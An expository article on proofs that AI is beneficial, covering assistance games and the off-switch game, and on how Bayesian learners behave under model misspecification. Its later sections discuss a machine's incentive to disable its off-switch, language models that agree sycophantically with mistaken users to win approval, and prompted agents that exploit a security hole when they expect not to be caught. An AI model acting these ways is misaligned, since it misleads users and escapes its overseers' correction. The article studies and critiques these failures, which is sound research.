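# Model misspecification and proofs that AI is beneficial: what the theorems guarantee when their assumptions are false

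## What a proof of benefit says and what it assumes

A benefit theorem is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a person is at least as well off with a machine as without it, or with one way of running the machine as with another. In the best-known examples, the machine does not know what a person wants, learns it from what the person does, and acts on the person's behalf. Every such theorem covers only certain preferences the person might have, certain ways the person might act on them, and certain environments in which the person and the machine might interact. This range of cases is the theorem's model class. If the real person or the real world falls outside it, the model is misspecified and the proof no longer applies.

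Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made theorems of this kind a research goal. In his 2017 slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he proposed first defining a formal problem, F, and assuming that the machine solves it arbitrarily well. The next step was to prove the "desired theorem" that the "human is provably better off with the robot", and only then to move the framework "gradually towards reality". In F, the machine's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and its best source of information about them is human behaviour. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell called provably beneficial systems the only option, short of having no computers at all.

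### Assistance games

A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each moment, with higher numbers for what the person likes better. Russell's essay for general readers, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a person enjoying a garden, where smelling a rose earns positive reward (though not for the hundredth time in a row) and pricking a finger on a thorn earns negative reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. A machine that does not know the person's reward function starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each candidate reward function. After watching the person act, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior. It multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability that a person with that reward function would have acted this way, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

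The multiplication needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, originally took the person to act optimally. A common softer rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(action a | situation s, reward function θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1. With two actions whose Q values differ by 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

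In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine passively observes a human and infers the human's reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with using IRL to build helpful machines. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function it infers will want coffee for itself in the morning, which is easy to fix by giving it the fixed objective of serving the human's reward. The second, harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is not a good way to teach a robot how to make it.

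Their remedy was a game for two players with one shared reward function. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and later writers mostly call it an assistance game. Its ingredients are:

- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- probabilities for the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ;
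- a prior over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

The game begins with a random draw of θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At every step both players act and receive the same reward. The value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the machine's posterior over θ, so the machine does not need to store the rest of the history.

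One of their examples shows why the human's side of the game matters. A human makes two items in all, paperclips or staples, and then a machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand and the true value is 0.51. A human who works as if alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The machine learns only that θ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she had made one of each, her items would have been worth 0.02 less, but a machine that interpreted this to mean she was nearly indifferent would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The best pair of policies therefore includes some teaching by the human. But the machine then interprets her behaviour correctly only if she does teach, and in the way its policy assumes.

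### The off-switch game

The cleanest benefit theorem comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a very small assistance game that models when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off. The machine is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. The human chooses as if she knows U, while the machine has only a prior over it. The machine moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or defer, meaning it proposes the action and abides by the human's decision, which yields U if she allows the action and 0 if she switches the machine off.

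Theorem 1 assumes a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U ≥ 0. Then, by the machine's estimate, deferring has at least as high an expected value as acting at once or switching off. If the prior gives positive probability both to U > 0 and to U < 0, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives.

The proof takes a few lines. A rational human stops a bad action and lets a good one through, so deferring yields max(U, 0). Whatever number U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Averaging over the prior preserves both inequalities:

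E[max(U, 0)] ≥ E[U] and E[max(U, 0)] ≥ 0

The gain over acting at once is the expected harm avoided, E[max(−U, 0)], which is positive whenever the prior gives some probability to U < 0. The gain over switching off is the expected good obtained, E[max(U, 0)], which is positive whenever the prior gives some probability to U > 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the smaller of the two gains and call it the machine's incentive to allow itself to be switched off.

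The condition for strict preference is easy to overlook. If the machine's prior over U is uniform from 5 to 95, acting at once and deferring both have an expected value of 50, so an optimal machine may do either. If it acts at once and the true U is −30, the human is worse off than with no machine, even though the machine followed an optimal policy.

The argument also assumes that the human's decision depends on U. Suppose instead that the switch worked at random, letting the action through with probability p regardless of U. Deferring would then be worth p · E[U], which never exceeds the larger of E[U] and 0. Waiting is worthwhile because the human stops the machine when U is negative and not otherwise.

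*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which Rob, a software assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice or ask her first. In the original version, Rob's prior for the value of the booking is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In Neth's version, Rob's prior is uniform between −10 and 90, so he is 90% sure that the booking is good for Alice. Booking outright is now worth 40. Alice approves with probability 0.9, and the approved bookings are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is still more than booking outright.

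Asking still does better by half a unit. For a uniform prior 100 units wide that reaches down to −L (with L below 50), the gain from asking is L²/200. That gives 8 when L is 40, 0.5 when L is 10, and 0.005 when L is 1. The incentive to ask remains as long as harm is possible, but it shrinks with the square of the largest possible loss. The theorem also assumes that asking has no downside. If interrupting Alice made her worse off by more than half a unit, Rob in the second version should book without asking.

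Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their result to a theorem on the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good showed that an agent that maximises expected utility, and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The analogy is close but imperfect, as Neth observes, because an agent that has looked at the evidence can still do what it judges best, while a machine that defers has bound itself to the human's answer. This difference doesn't matter if the human is rational, since a rational human approves only when U is at least 0, but it can matter a great deal if the human sometimes sends misleading signals.

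### The three assumed parts

Written generally, a benefit theorem has this form:

for every preference θ, every human behaviour h and every environment e in the model class, benefit(θ, h, e) ≥ b

Here the benefit is the human's reward with the machine minus the human's reward under a stated baseline, and b is the guaranteed amount. Some theorems guarantee this benefit in each case, others only on average over a prior.

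In the off-switch game, b is 0 and the comparison is with acting at once or switching off. The assumed preferences are the values of U to which the prior gives some probability. The assumed behaviour is that the human allows the action if U ≥ 0 and otherwise presses the switch. In the assumed environment, there is only one decision, the switch works, asking is free, being off is worth exactly 0, and the human's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the machine could learn about U in some other way, it might have reason to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide on its own. They also name model misspecification as a subject for future work.

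Theorem 1 contains two claims, and only one depends on the machine's prior. The first is that a machine that defers does a rational human no harm, whatever U is. The second concerns the machine's choice to defer, which it makes by comparing averages over its prior. Russell's summaries of the assistance-game results differ on whether the prior matters. In the essay for general readers, he wrote that in some cases the human's expected reward is higher with the machine "regardless of what the human's actual reward function is", under assumptions he called "reasonable (if not strictly true)". In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote more carefully that the machine has non-negative value to humans "under certain assumptions about the support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of reward functions that the prior does not rule out. The prior from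 5 to 95 shows that the later summary is correct.

The three parts also rest on an assumption about the machine itself, which Russell's plan makes at the outset, that it solves F arbitrarily well. Neth doubts that a real machine could. Exact updating by Bayes' rule is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method, so a machine would have to approximate it. A machine that gives some probability to updating incorrectly can then, in some situations, rationally turn down free information. The machine also might not maximise expected utility. Designers might want it to give extra weight to worst cases, and under several decision theories of that sort learning is not always worthwhile. These objections would apply even if the model class fitted people perfectly.

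*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) varies the earlier model. The human first gives the machine a record of her earlier choices, from which it forms its posterior, and her sense of utility may be noisy. If she is fully rational, the machine again never has reason to disable the switch. If she is not, the machine has reason to defer to her only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

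### Proofs from 2026

A block-building example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much the assumed human behaviour matters. Two blocks are already stacked. The human will place one more and the machine another, and there are two possible target shapes. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. A machine that does ordinary IRL assumes the human builds as if alone. Under that assumption, a side block is the only sensible move for the first shape and one of two sensible moves for the second, so it is twice as likely if the first shape is the target. If the machine gave the first shape prior probability b, its posterior after seeing a side block is 2b/(1 + b), and assuming a more rational human cannot raise it further. If b is below 1/3, the posterior stays under one half, and the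 machine completes the second shape whatever the human does.

If the machine instead assumes that the human chooses with its response in mind, a side block identifies the first shape with certainty, from any prior that does not exclude that shape. The pair then does as well as if the machine had known the goal all along. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove the same for every "action-separable" game, meaning one where the human can signal each goal unambiguously without giving up any reward. The proof holds in the limit where both players are perfectly rational, and it assumes that both know the prior.

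*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) goes further in one respect, since the human and assistant have to learn how to work together while they play. Before the online assistance game starts, nature chooses a preference for each of its T rounds from a finite set. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not the preference, and responds. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

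The measure of success is assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, picked in hindsight) − (total reward actually earned)

The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the ideal the players have to match. For α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the average reward is at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned. If the players agree beforehand on a codebook that translates strings of human actions into assistant policies, the rate improves to T^(1/2), which is the best possible in T, again up to logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants that depend on the number of actions, regret per round is about 0.1 without the codebook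 and 0.01 with it.

The figure of 63% comes from the structure of the problem. An assistant's policy amounts to a list with one response for each human action, and the human picks the response that best suits their current preference. The longer the list, the less each new entry adds. This property, called submodularity, lets known algorithms find a list worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as much as the best one. An efficient algorithm that guaranteed a larger fraction would also do so for the classic problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they cover as many elements as possible. The elements correspond to preferences, the sets to assistant actions, and k to the number of signals the human has. No efficient algorithm can do this unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that nobody has proved or refuted.

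The rate is T^(3/4) because the two players learn separately. In each round the human works out a joint plan for both players from all the preferences so far, and plays her half of it. The assistant tries to follow the plan by running a separate learner for each human action. An assistant that has to follow p changes of plan loses about √(T · p), and the plan changes about √T times, so the loss is about T^(3/4). With a codebook, the human can spell out each new plan, so the assistant no longer has to find it by trial and error.

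This is an advance on a one-move game, but it is not yet the theorem Russell wants, because it guarantees a fraction of what the best pair of policies would earn rather than an improvement on having no assistant. If the best pair would earn 0.9 per round and the human could earn 0.8 with an idle assistant, the guarantee is about 0.57. The players may well do better than that, but the theorem does not rule out that the human would have been better off alone.

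Its assumptions fall under the same three headings. The set of possible preferences is finite, and the human's algorithm works with all of it, while the assistant needs to know only its own actions and the reward. The assistant therefore has no prior over preferences that could be wrong, which is a considerable merit. It instead observes the true reward after every round, whereas the machine's policy in the original CIRL game depends only on states and actions. Russell's earlier essay gives a reason for caution about assuming that reward is observed, which is that the environment can supply a machine only with information about reward, not with actual reward. A click or a rating, for example, is a human action and may be mistaken.

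The proof assumes that nature fixes the preferences in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the guarantee fails if nature can instead choose each preference in light of earlier play. In their counterexample, the players are rewarded only when the assistant names the preference correctly, and the human has one fewer signal than there are preferences. Nature can then always pick a preference that the assistant will name correctly at most half the time. With three preferences, a fixed code would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds, so the players fall short of the full benchmark (α = 1) by at least T/6, however long they learn. With five preferences, the same reasoning shows that they miss even the 63% target. The guarantee therefore does not cover a person whose tastes shift in response to an assistant, though the loss in practice could be much smaller because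 such a person is not a malicious opponent.

The assumption about human behaviour is the most demanding. In the off-switch game, the human only had to press a switch when an action was bad for her. Here she has to know the reward function and run the prescribed algorithm, which re-optimises a joint plan for two players each round using the whole history of her preferences. Someone who does what seems best today, as most people would with an assistant, is outside the model class, so the 63% is not guaranteed for her.

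## What misspecification is and what a learner does when the truth is missing

When no hypothesis in the machine's model class correctly describes a person, the machine still updates on what she does as it would for anyone else. Its probabilities must sum to one, so they all go to false hypotheses. Statisticians and economists know a fair amount about which false hypotheses end up with the most probability and how an agent behaves once it believes them.

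### The definition

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if at least one setting of its parameters describes exactly how the data arose. Otherwise the model is misspecified. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the true distribution of an outcome y, and Q is the distribution under some hypothesis, then

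KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln[P(y) / Q(y)]

This is the average amount by which the log probability of what actually happens is higher under P than under Q. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A model class is misspecified if even its best member has a positive divergence from the truth:

min over θ of KL(P ‖ Q_θ) > 0

Take a fair coin, and a learner that considers only two possibilities: a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one that lands heads with probability 0.7. The divergences are:

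- for the 0.2 coin, 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.223 nats;
- for the 0.7 coin, 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087 nats.

The smaller number is above zero, so the class is misspecified. More tosses cannot fix this, because they only change the probabilities the learner assigns to the hypotheses it already has.

A learner can also be wrong or unsure because it gave the truth a low prior probability or has seen too little data. More data fixes both problems. Suppose the learner does consider a fair coin, but starts out thinking this a million times less likely than the 0.7 coin. Each toss favours the fair coin by 0.087 nats on average, so the learner considers the two equally likely after about 160 tosses (ln 1,000,000 is about 13.8). If the fair coin's prior probability were exactly zero, it would stay at zero, since Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood.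 Jewson notes that the influence of the prior fades as the sample grows, while the effect of a misspecified model generally does not.

Non-identifiability is a different problem, in which the truth is in the class but the data can't distinguish it from another member. Suppose the true value is 0.7 and the learner hears only whether each pair of tosses matched. A 0.3 coin and a 0.7 coin both produce matching pairs 58% of the time, so no number of these reports will tell them apart. Both attain the smallest divergence, which is zero. Seeing the individual tosses would distinguish them. This problem is severe when inferring preferences from choices, because a preference combined with one bias can predict the same choices as a different preference combined with another bias.

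Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define correct specification and identification separately. A class is correctly specified if some member matches the truth for every action, and identified if all the best-fitting members make the same predictions. They don't require the data to determine θ, which is reasonable for agents whose payoffs depend only on what they do and what they observe. But an assistant's payoff depends on what the person wants, so it needs to know θ as well as make good predictions.

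Some benefit theorems rely on ordinary uncertainty about which hypothesis in the class is true. In the off-switch game, for example, the machine defers because it is unsure of U. But the spread of a posterior doesn't show whether the class contains the truth. If a coin's true bias is neither 0.2 nor 0.7, a learner split evenly between those two values is already misspecified, and after a few hundred tosses it will usually be confident in one of them even though both are wrong.

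### Where the posterior goes

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions, even if the model is wrong, the posterior eventually concentrates on the set of hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to very large model classes and showed how fast the posterior concentrates. Their theorem requires independent observations from a single distribution, a prior that puts enough probability near the closest member, and a limit on the complexity of the class.

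The reason is the law of large numbers. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the log odds are a sum with one term per observation. The average term approaches the difference between the two divergences. With equal priors, the odds for hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2 after n observations are therefore roughly

exp(n · [KL(P ‖ Q₂) − KL(P ‖ Q₁)])

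In the coin example, each head multiplies the odds for the 0.7 coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A head and a tail together multiply them by about 1.31. After 100 tosses with exactly 50 heads, the odds for the 0.7 coin are about 800,000 to 1. But about one time in ten, a fair coin gives 43 heads or fewer in 100 tosses, which puts the 0.2 coin ahead. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that the 0.2 coin is ahead is below one in ten thousand.

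The learner can now bet on the next toss, winning 1 on heads and losing 1.5 on tails. The bet is worth taking if the probability of heads is above 0.6.

| State of belief | Probability of heads | Apparent value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds, before any tosses | 0.45 | −0.375 |
| Certain of the 0.2 coin | 0.2 | −1 |
| Certain of the 0.7 coin | 0.7 | +0.25 |
| The truth | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The learner rightly turns the bet down before the first toss, but learning makes its decisions worse. Once it assigns more than 80% probability to the 0.7 coin, it starts to accept the bet, and from then on it loses 0.25 per toss on average while expecting to win that much.

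The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose the true U is −30 and the machine with the prior from 5 to 95 measures U with normally distributed noise before it chooses. Its posterior concentrates at 5, the closest value its prior allows, so it still acts at once. With a prior from −10 to 90, the posterior would concentrate at −10 and the machine would correctly not act. Both priors exclude the true value by a wide margin, but the outcome for the human depends on whether the closest value the prior allows is on the same side of zero as the true one.

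Berk also showed by example that if several members tie for closest, the posterior need not settle on any of them. A learner that considers only a 0.3 coin and a 0.7 coin, and watches a fair one, has odds of (7/3)^(heads − tails) for the 0.7 coin. After 10,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by around 100 either way, which makes the learner all but certain of one hypothesis. Yet the hypothesis it favors keeps switching, however long the tosses go on. At most moments, the learner is very confident and an observer would see no sign that its belief will reverse.

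Even when the posterior settles on a sensible value, its intervals around that value can be too narrow. Suppose a model correctly describes the average of some measurements but assumes their standard deviation is 1 when it is really 2. The posterior centres on the right average, but its 95% intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the right value only about 67% of the time. Jewson describes this as a general failure under misspecification, where the posterior's intervals no longer have their stated coverage.

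### Why good predictions do not guarantee good decisions

Realizability is the assumption that the truth has positive prior probability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that real agents cannot count on it. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold an exact model of the world, let alone of every way the world might be. The problem is especially acute for an assistant, because the world it has to model includes a person who reacts to it.

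Bayesian learning does keep one guarantee without realizability. Think of each hypothesis h as an expert, and of its prior probability π(h) as the learner's initial trust in it. The learner's own probability for any sequence of evidence e is a weighted average over the experts, so it is at least π(h) · h(e). Taking logarithms gives

learner's total log loss ≤ expert's total log loss + ln(1/π(h))

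Log loss is the negative log of the probability the learner gave to what happened. The extra term is a constant, so its contribution per observation becomes negligible as data accumulate. In the coin example, it adds a total of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, for a sequence of any length. A learner with a rich enough set of experts will therefore predict nearly as well as the best of them, whether or not any of them is true.

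This gives no bound on how good the learner's actions are. In the coin example, the learner predicts at most 0.69 nats worse over 1,000 tosses than someone who was sure of the 0.7 coin from the start, yet it loses about 250 on the bet. The bound compares the learner with the best predictor in the class, which is the 0.7 coin, and someone who believed in that coin would also take the bet. Someone certain of the 0.2 coin would have predicted considerably worse but would have declined the bet and lost nothing. Log loss averages over all the evidence, whereas a decision can depend on whether one probability is above or below 0.6.

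Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the gap with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable environment and would need unlimited computing power. Its predictions have bounded loss compared with any computable predictor, even if the world itself is not computable. But all known results on the quality of its actions assume realizability. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody knows whether AIXI would act well or badly without that assumption.

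They also list what else can fail when the truth is missing. The posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages, causal structure and latent variables can be bad. Latent variables are quantities that the learner infers but never observes, such as a person's preferences when a machine learns from her behaviour. The remaining guarantee therefore covers predictions of what she will do, but not the preferences that the machine needs to know.

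### When the posterior misses even the best member

An ordinary statistical problem can violate the conditions of the convergence theorems. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a regression in which the posterior moved away from the best available model as the data accumulated.

In the experiment, a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are exactly zero. The learner considers models in which y is a polynomial in x plus noise, with up to 50 powers of x in one illustration. The best of these models is also the simplest, in which y is zero on average whatever x is. It has substantial prior probability and is correct about the average. The class is wrong only in assuming that the noise has the same variance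 everywhere.

As the sample grew, the posterior nevertheless put most of its probability on increasingly complicated polynomials, and its predictions of y were poor. This happened even though the extra points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the line the learner should find. When Grünwald and van Ommen left those points out, which made the noise assumption true, standard Bayesian learning did very well. In a version with a single large model of fixed size, the posterior eventually found the best member, but it needed vastly more data than a correct model would.

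This happens because a mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any one of them. With the coins, giving 40% weight to the 0.2 coin and 60% to the 0.7 coin predicts heads with probability exactly 0.5. In the regression, wiggly curves that agree near x = 0 and disagree elsewhere combine into a prediction that is confident near zero and vague elsewhere. This roughly matches the true pattern of noise, which no single hypothesis in the class can express. The posterior therefore gets a better log loss than the best single hypothesis by spreading over many bad ones, an effect called hypercompression. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) says this requires the class to be misspecified and non-convex, meaning that mixtures of its members are not themselves members. Spreading over bad hypotheses improves the log loss but gives bad estimates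 of y.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to raise the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is standard updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Their SafeBayes algorithm picks η from the data, and chose about 0.4 in one illustration. It did much better than standard updating when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) proves that, for a common family of regression models, a suitable η makes the posterior concentrate around the best approximation to the truth. It also gives real-data examples in which the method substantially outperforms standard updating.

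The remedy only leads the learner to the best member of the class, which may still be a bad basis for action. In the coin example, a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 needs ten times as many tosses to reach the same confidence in the 0.7 coin, and then takes the same losing bet. Jewson surveys other repairs that replace the log loss with a different measure of fit. These can change which member counts as closest and make the answer less sensitive to outliers, but the learner still has to choose from the same class.

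Grünwald and van Ommen showed the regression result by simulation. An earlier proof by Grünwald and John Langford covers a more artificial classification problem. It is less clear how often the failure occurs in practice, but the assumption behind it has an obvious counterpart in models of people. A Boltzmann model with a single β treats a person as equally reliable in every situation, but most people choose carefully in some situations and carelessly in others. Convergence to the best-fitting preference therefore needs to be checked, although this mismatch doesn't prove that the same failure would follow.

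### When the learner's actions change its data

So far the data have come from a source that the learner cannot affect. But an assistant constantly affects its data, because its actions change the situations in which the person chooses. The best-fitting hypothesis therefore depends on the assistant's behavior, which in turn depends on the hypothesis it believes.

Esponda and Pouzo's equilibrium concept, which combines Berk's result with the Nash equilibrium of game theory, describes where this loop can come to rest. Let σ(x) be the probability that the agent takes action x, let Q(· | x) be the true distribution of consequences, and let Q_θ(· | x) be the distribution under hypothesis θ. The divergence that matters weights each action by how often the agent takes it:

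K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · KL(Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x))

A behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that gives probability only to hypotheses θ with the smallest K(σ, θ). This belief only has to fit the agent's own experience as well as any hypothesis in the class can, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it would have to be true.

One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises students after each performance. The students' performances are independent of each other and of the feedback. Because extreme results are rare, a bad performance tends to be followed by a better one, and a good performance tends to be followed by a worse one. The instructor doesn't consider this explanation and credits the change to the feedback. Since criticism mostly follows bad performances, the instructor concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm, and in equilibrium criticises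 even some above-average performances. Observing more students would not correct the error, because their results would show the same pattern.

Another example shows that the loop can prevent an agent from settling on any single action. A seller with no costs can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The seller believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside these ranges. If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3, which matches average sales at that price exactly but predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price. If the seller always charges 10, every best-fitting hypothesis implies that a price of 2 would earn more. Because always charging one price leads the seller to expect more revenue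 from the other, the only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and wrongly believes that both prices earn about 66.7.

The seller's average revenue is then 66.7 too, compared with 68 for always charging the low price, so the permanent error loses only 1.3 in this case. Sometimes such an error causes no loss. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a worker facing a progressive tax who wrongly believes that the marginal rate is the same at every income. If the worker estimates the marginal rate directly, they choose exactly the optimal effort. If they instead assume that the marginal rate equals the average rate, which is lower, they work too much. Both models are misspecified, and the harm depends on whether the model is right about the one quantity the decision depends on.

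Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium of a version of the game with slightly perturbed payoffs. They do not prove that it settles down, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) starts from the observation that it sometimes doesn't.

### Language models as misspecified learners

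Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In their model, an AI system can either agree with a mistaken user (sycophancy) or correct them (honesty). The user approves of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H, and the system's objective is to win approval. The system is misspecified because it assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. None of its hypotheses therefore describes a user who usually approves of both responses, or rarely approves of either.

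If the system agrees a fraction π of the time, the best-fitting hypothesis is

θ* = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

and the system prefers to agree whenever θ* is above 0.5. Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.9, so that honesty is clearly the better policy. A system that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, infers that corrections would win approval only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. A system that always corrects learns that θ is 0.1 and goes on correcting. Both habits are stable, and the system slides towards agreement if agreeing makes up more than 80% of its record. If approval is rare either way, say 0.3 and 0.4, each habit makes the other look better and the system switches back and forth.

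Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist exactly when p_H > 0.5 > p_S. For a system with a correct model, p_H > p_S would be enough. If all pairs of probabilities were equally likely, the correct model would lead to honesty in half of the cases and the misspecified one would guarantee it in a quarter. The cutoff of 0.5 comes from the assumption that the probabilities sum to one, so a different misspecified model would have a different cutoff. The same mathematics applies to hallucination if we replace agreement with a fluent falsehood.

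They formally define a model class as misspecified when the true process lies outside its closure (the class together with anything its members approximate arbitrarily well). Their practical test checks whether the smallest KL divergence is positive for some single action, but it wrongly classifies their own example as correctly specified. In that example, θ = 0.6 perfectly fits the results of agreeing and θ = 0.1 perfectly fits the results of correcting, but no single value fits both. The test therefore has to use the same θ for all actions. A system that only ever agrees receives feedback that matches its model exactly, so nothing in that feedback shows that the model is wrong.

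Xu and colleagues describe all the behaviour that might persist, including cycles, using a later concept of Esponda and Pouzo's called Berk-Nash rationalizability. The procedure starts with every possible action, removes those that are not optimal under any belief the agent could learn from some mixture of the remaining actions, and repeats until no more can be removed. They propose to call an AI system safe if no unsafe action survives. This standard does not require the truth to be in the system's model class, an advantage over most benefit theorems, but checking it requires knowing both the true process and the model class.

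Xu and colleagues experimented on six models from four developers: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the first experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat. The model then chose whether to agree with the user or correct them, aiming to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1. The experiment covered a 10 × 10 grid of values for p_S and p_H, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. The models' weights stayed fixed, and each model saw only its ten most recent interactions.

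The median rate of sycophancy over the last steps was close to zero for all six models when p_S was low and p_H was high, and close to 100% when p_S was high and p_H was low. When both were high, results varied widely and models often stuck with sycophancy. When both were low, models switched between the two actions most often. Xu and colleagues consider this pattern strong evidence for their theory.

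Much of it would also appear if the models had no false assumption. A correct learner would behave the same way in the two clear-cut quadrants. In each of the other two, agreeing is the better action at some grid points and correcting at others, so a correct learner's results would also vary widely. A learner that simply repeats whatever just worked and otherwise tries the alternative would also switch often when rewards are rare. The most telling cases are those in which p_H > p_S > 0.5, where a correct learner with enough experience would be honest. But even a learner with no false assumption could get stuck on agreeing there if it rarely experiments. If agreeing works 60% of the time and it hardly ever tries correcting, it won't find out that correcting works 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues assume that the models treat agreement and honesty as opposites, but do not measure whether they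 do. Asking each model how often it expected the untried action to succeed would have helped separate the two explanations.

The second experiment concerned deception. An honest report earned a reward of 10, while exploiting a security hole earned 100 if the model got away with it and −100 if it was caught. Exploiting has a higher expected reward than honesty only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. In the theory, an agent that cannot believe the risk is above 10% will go on exploiting whatever happens. If the true risk is 80%, it expects to earn at least 80 per attempt but loses 60 on average.

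Xu and colleagues created such agents with prompts. They told the first agent that it estimated the risk of detection at less than 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They told the second that it estimated the risk at more than 90%, and the third to use the observed frequency but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. They then varied the true risk from 0% to 100%. The first agent exploited the hole nearly 100% of the time, even as detection approached certainty. The second almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. The third exploited it less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when the risk was above 45%.

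These results show that the models followed their instructions. The theory is about beliefs that a learner cannot revise because of how it represents the world. Here the beliefs came from the prompt, which in the first case also included an instruction not to learn. The experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test whether any language model has such limits of its own.

Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should build systems whose model class leaves out the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This is in effect deliberate misspecification in a safe direction. It works within their model, where an agent that always puts the risk of detection above 45% stays honest whatever the true risk is. But the threshold depends on the stakes. An agent whose estimate can't fall below 90% will still deceive once success is worth more than 1,000, because a 10% chance of that reward outweighs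 both the penalty and the reward for honesty.

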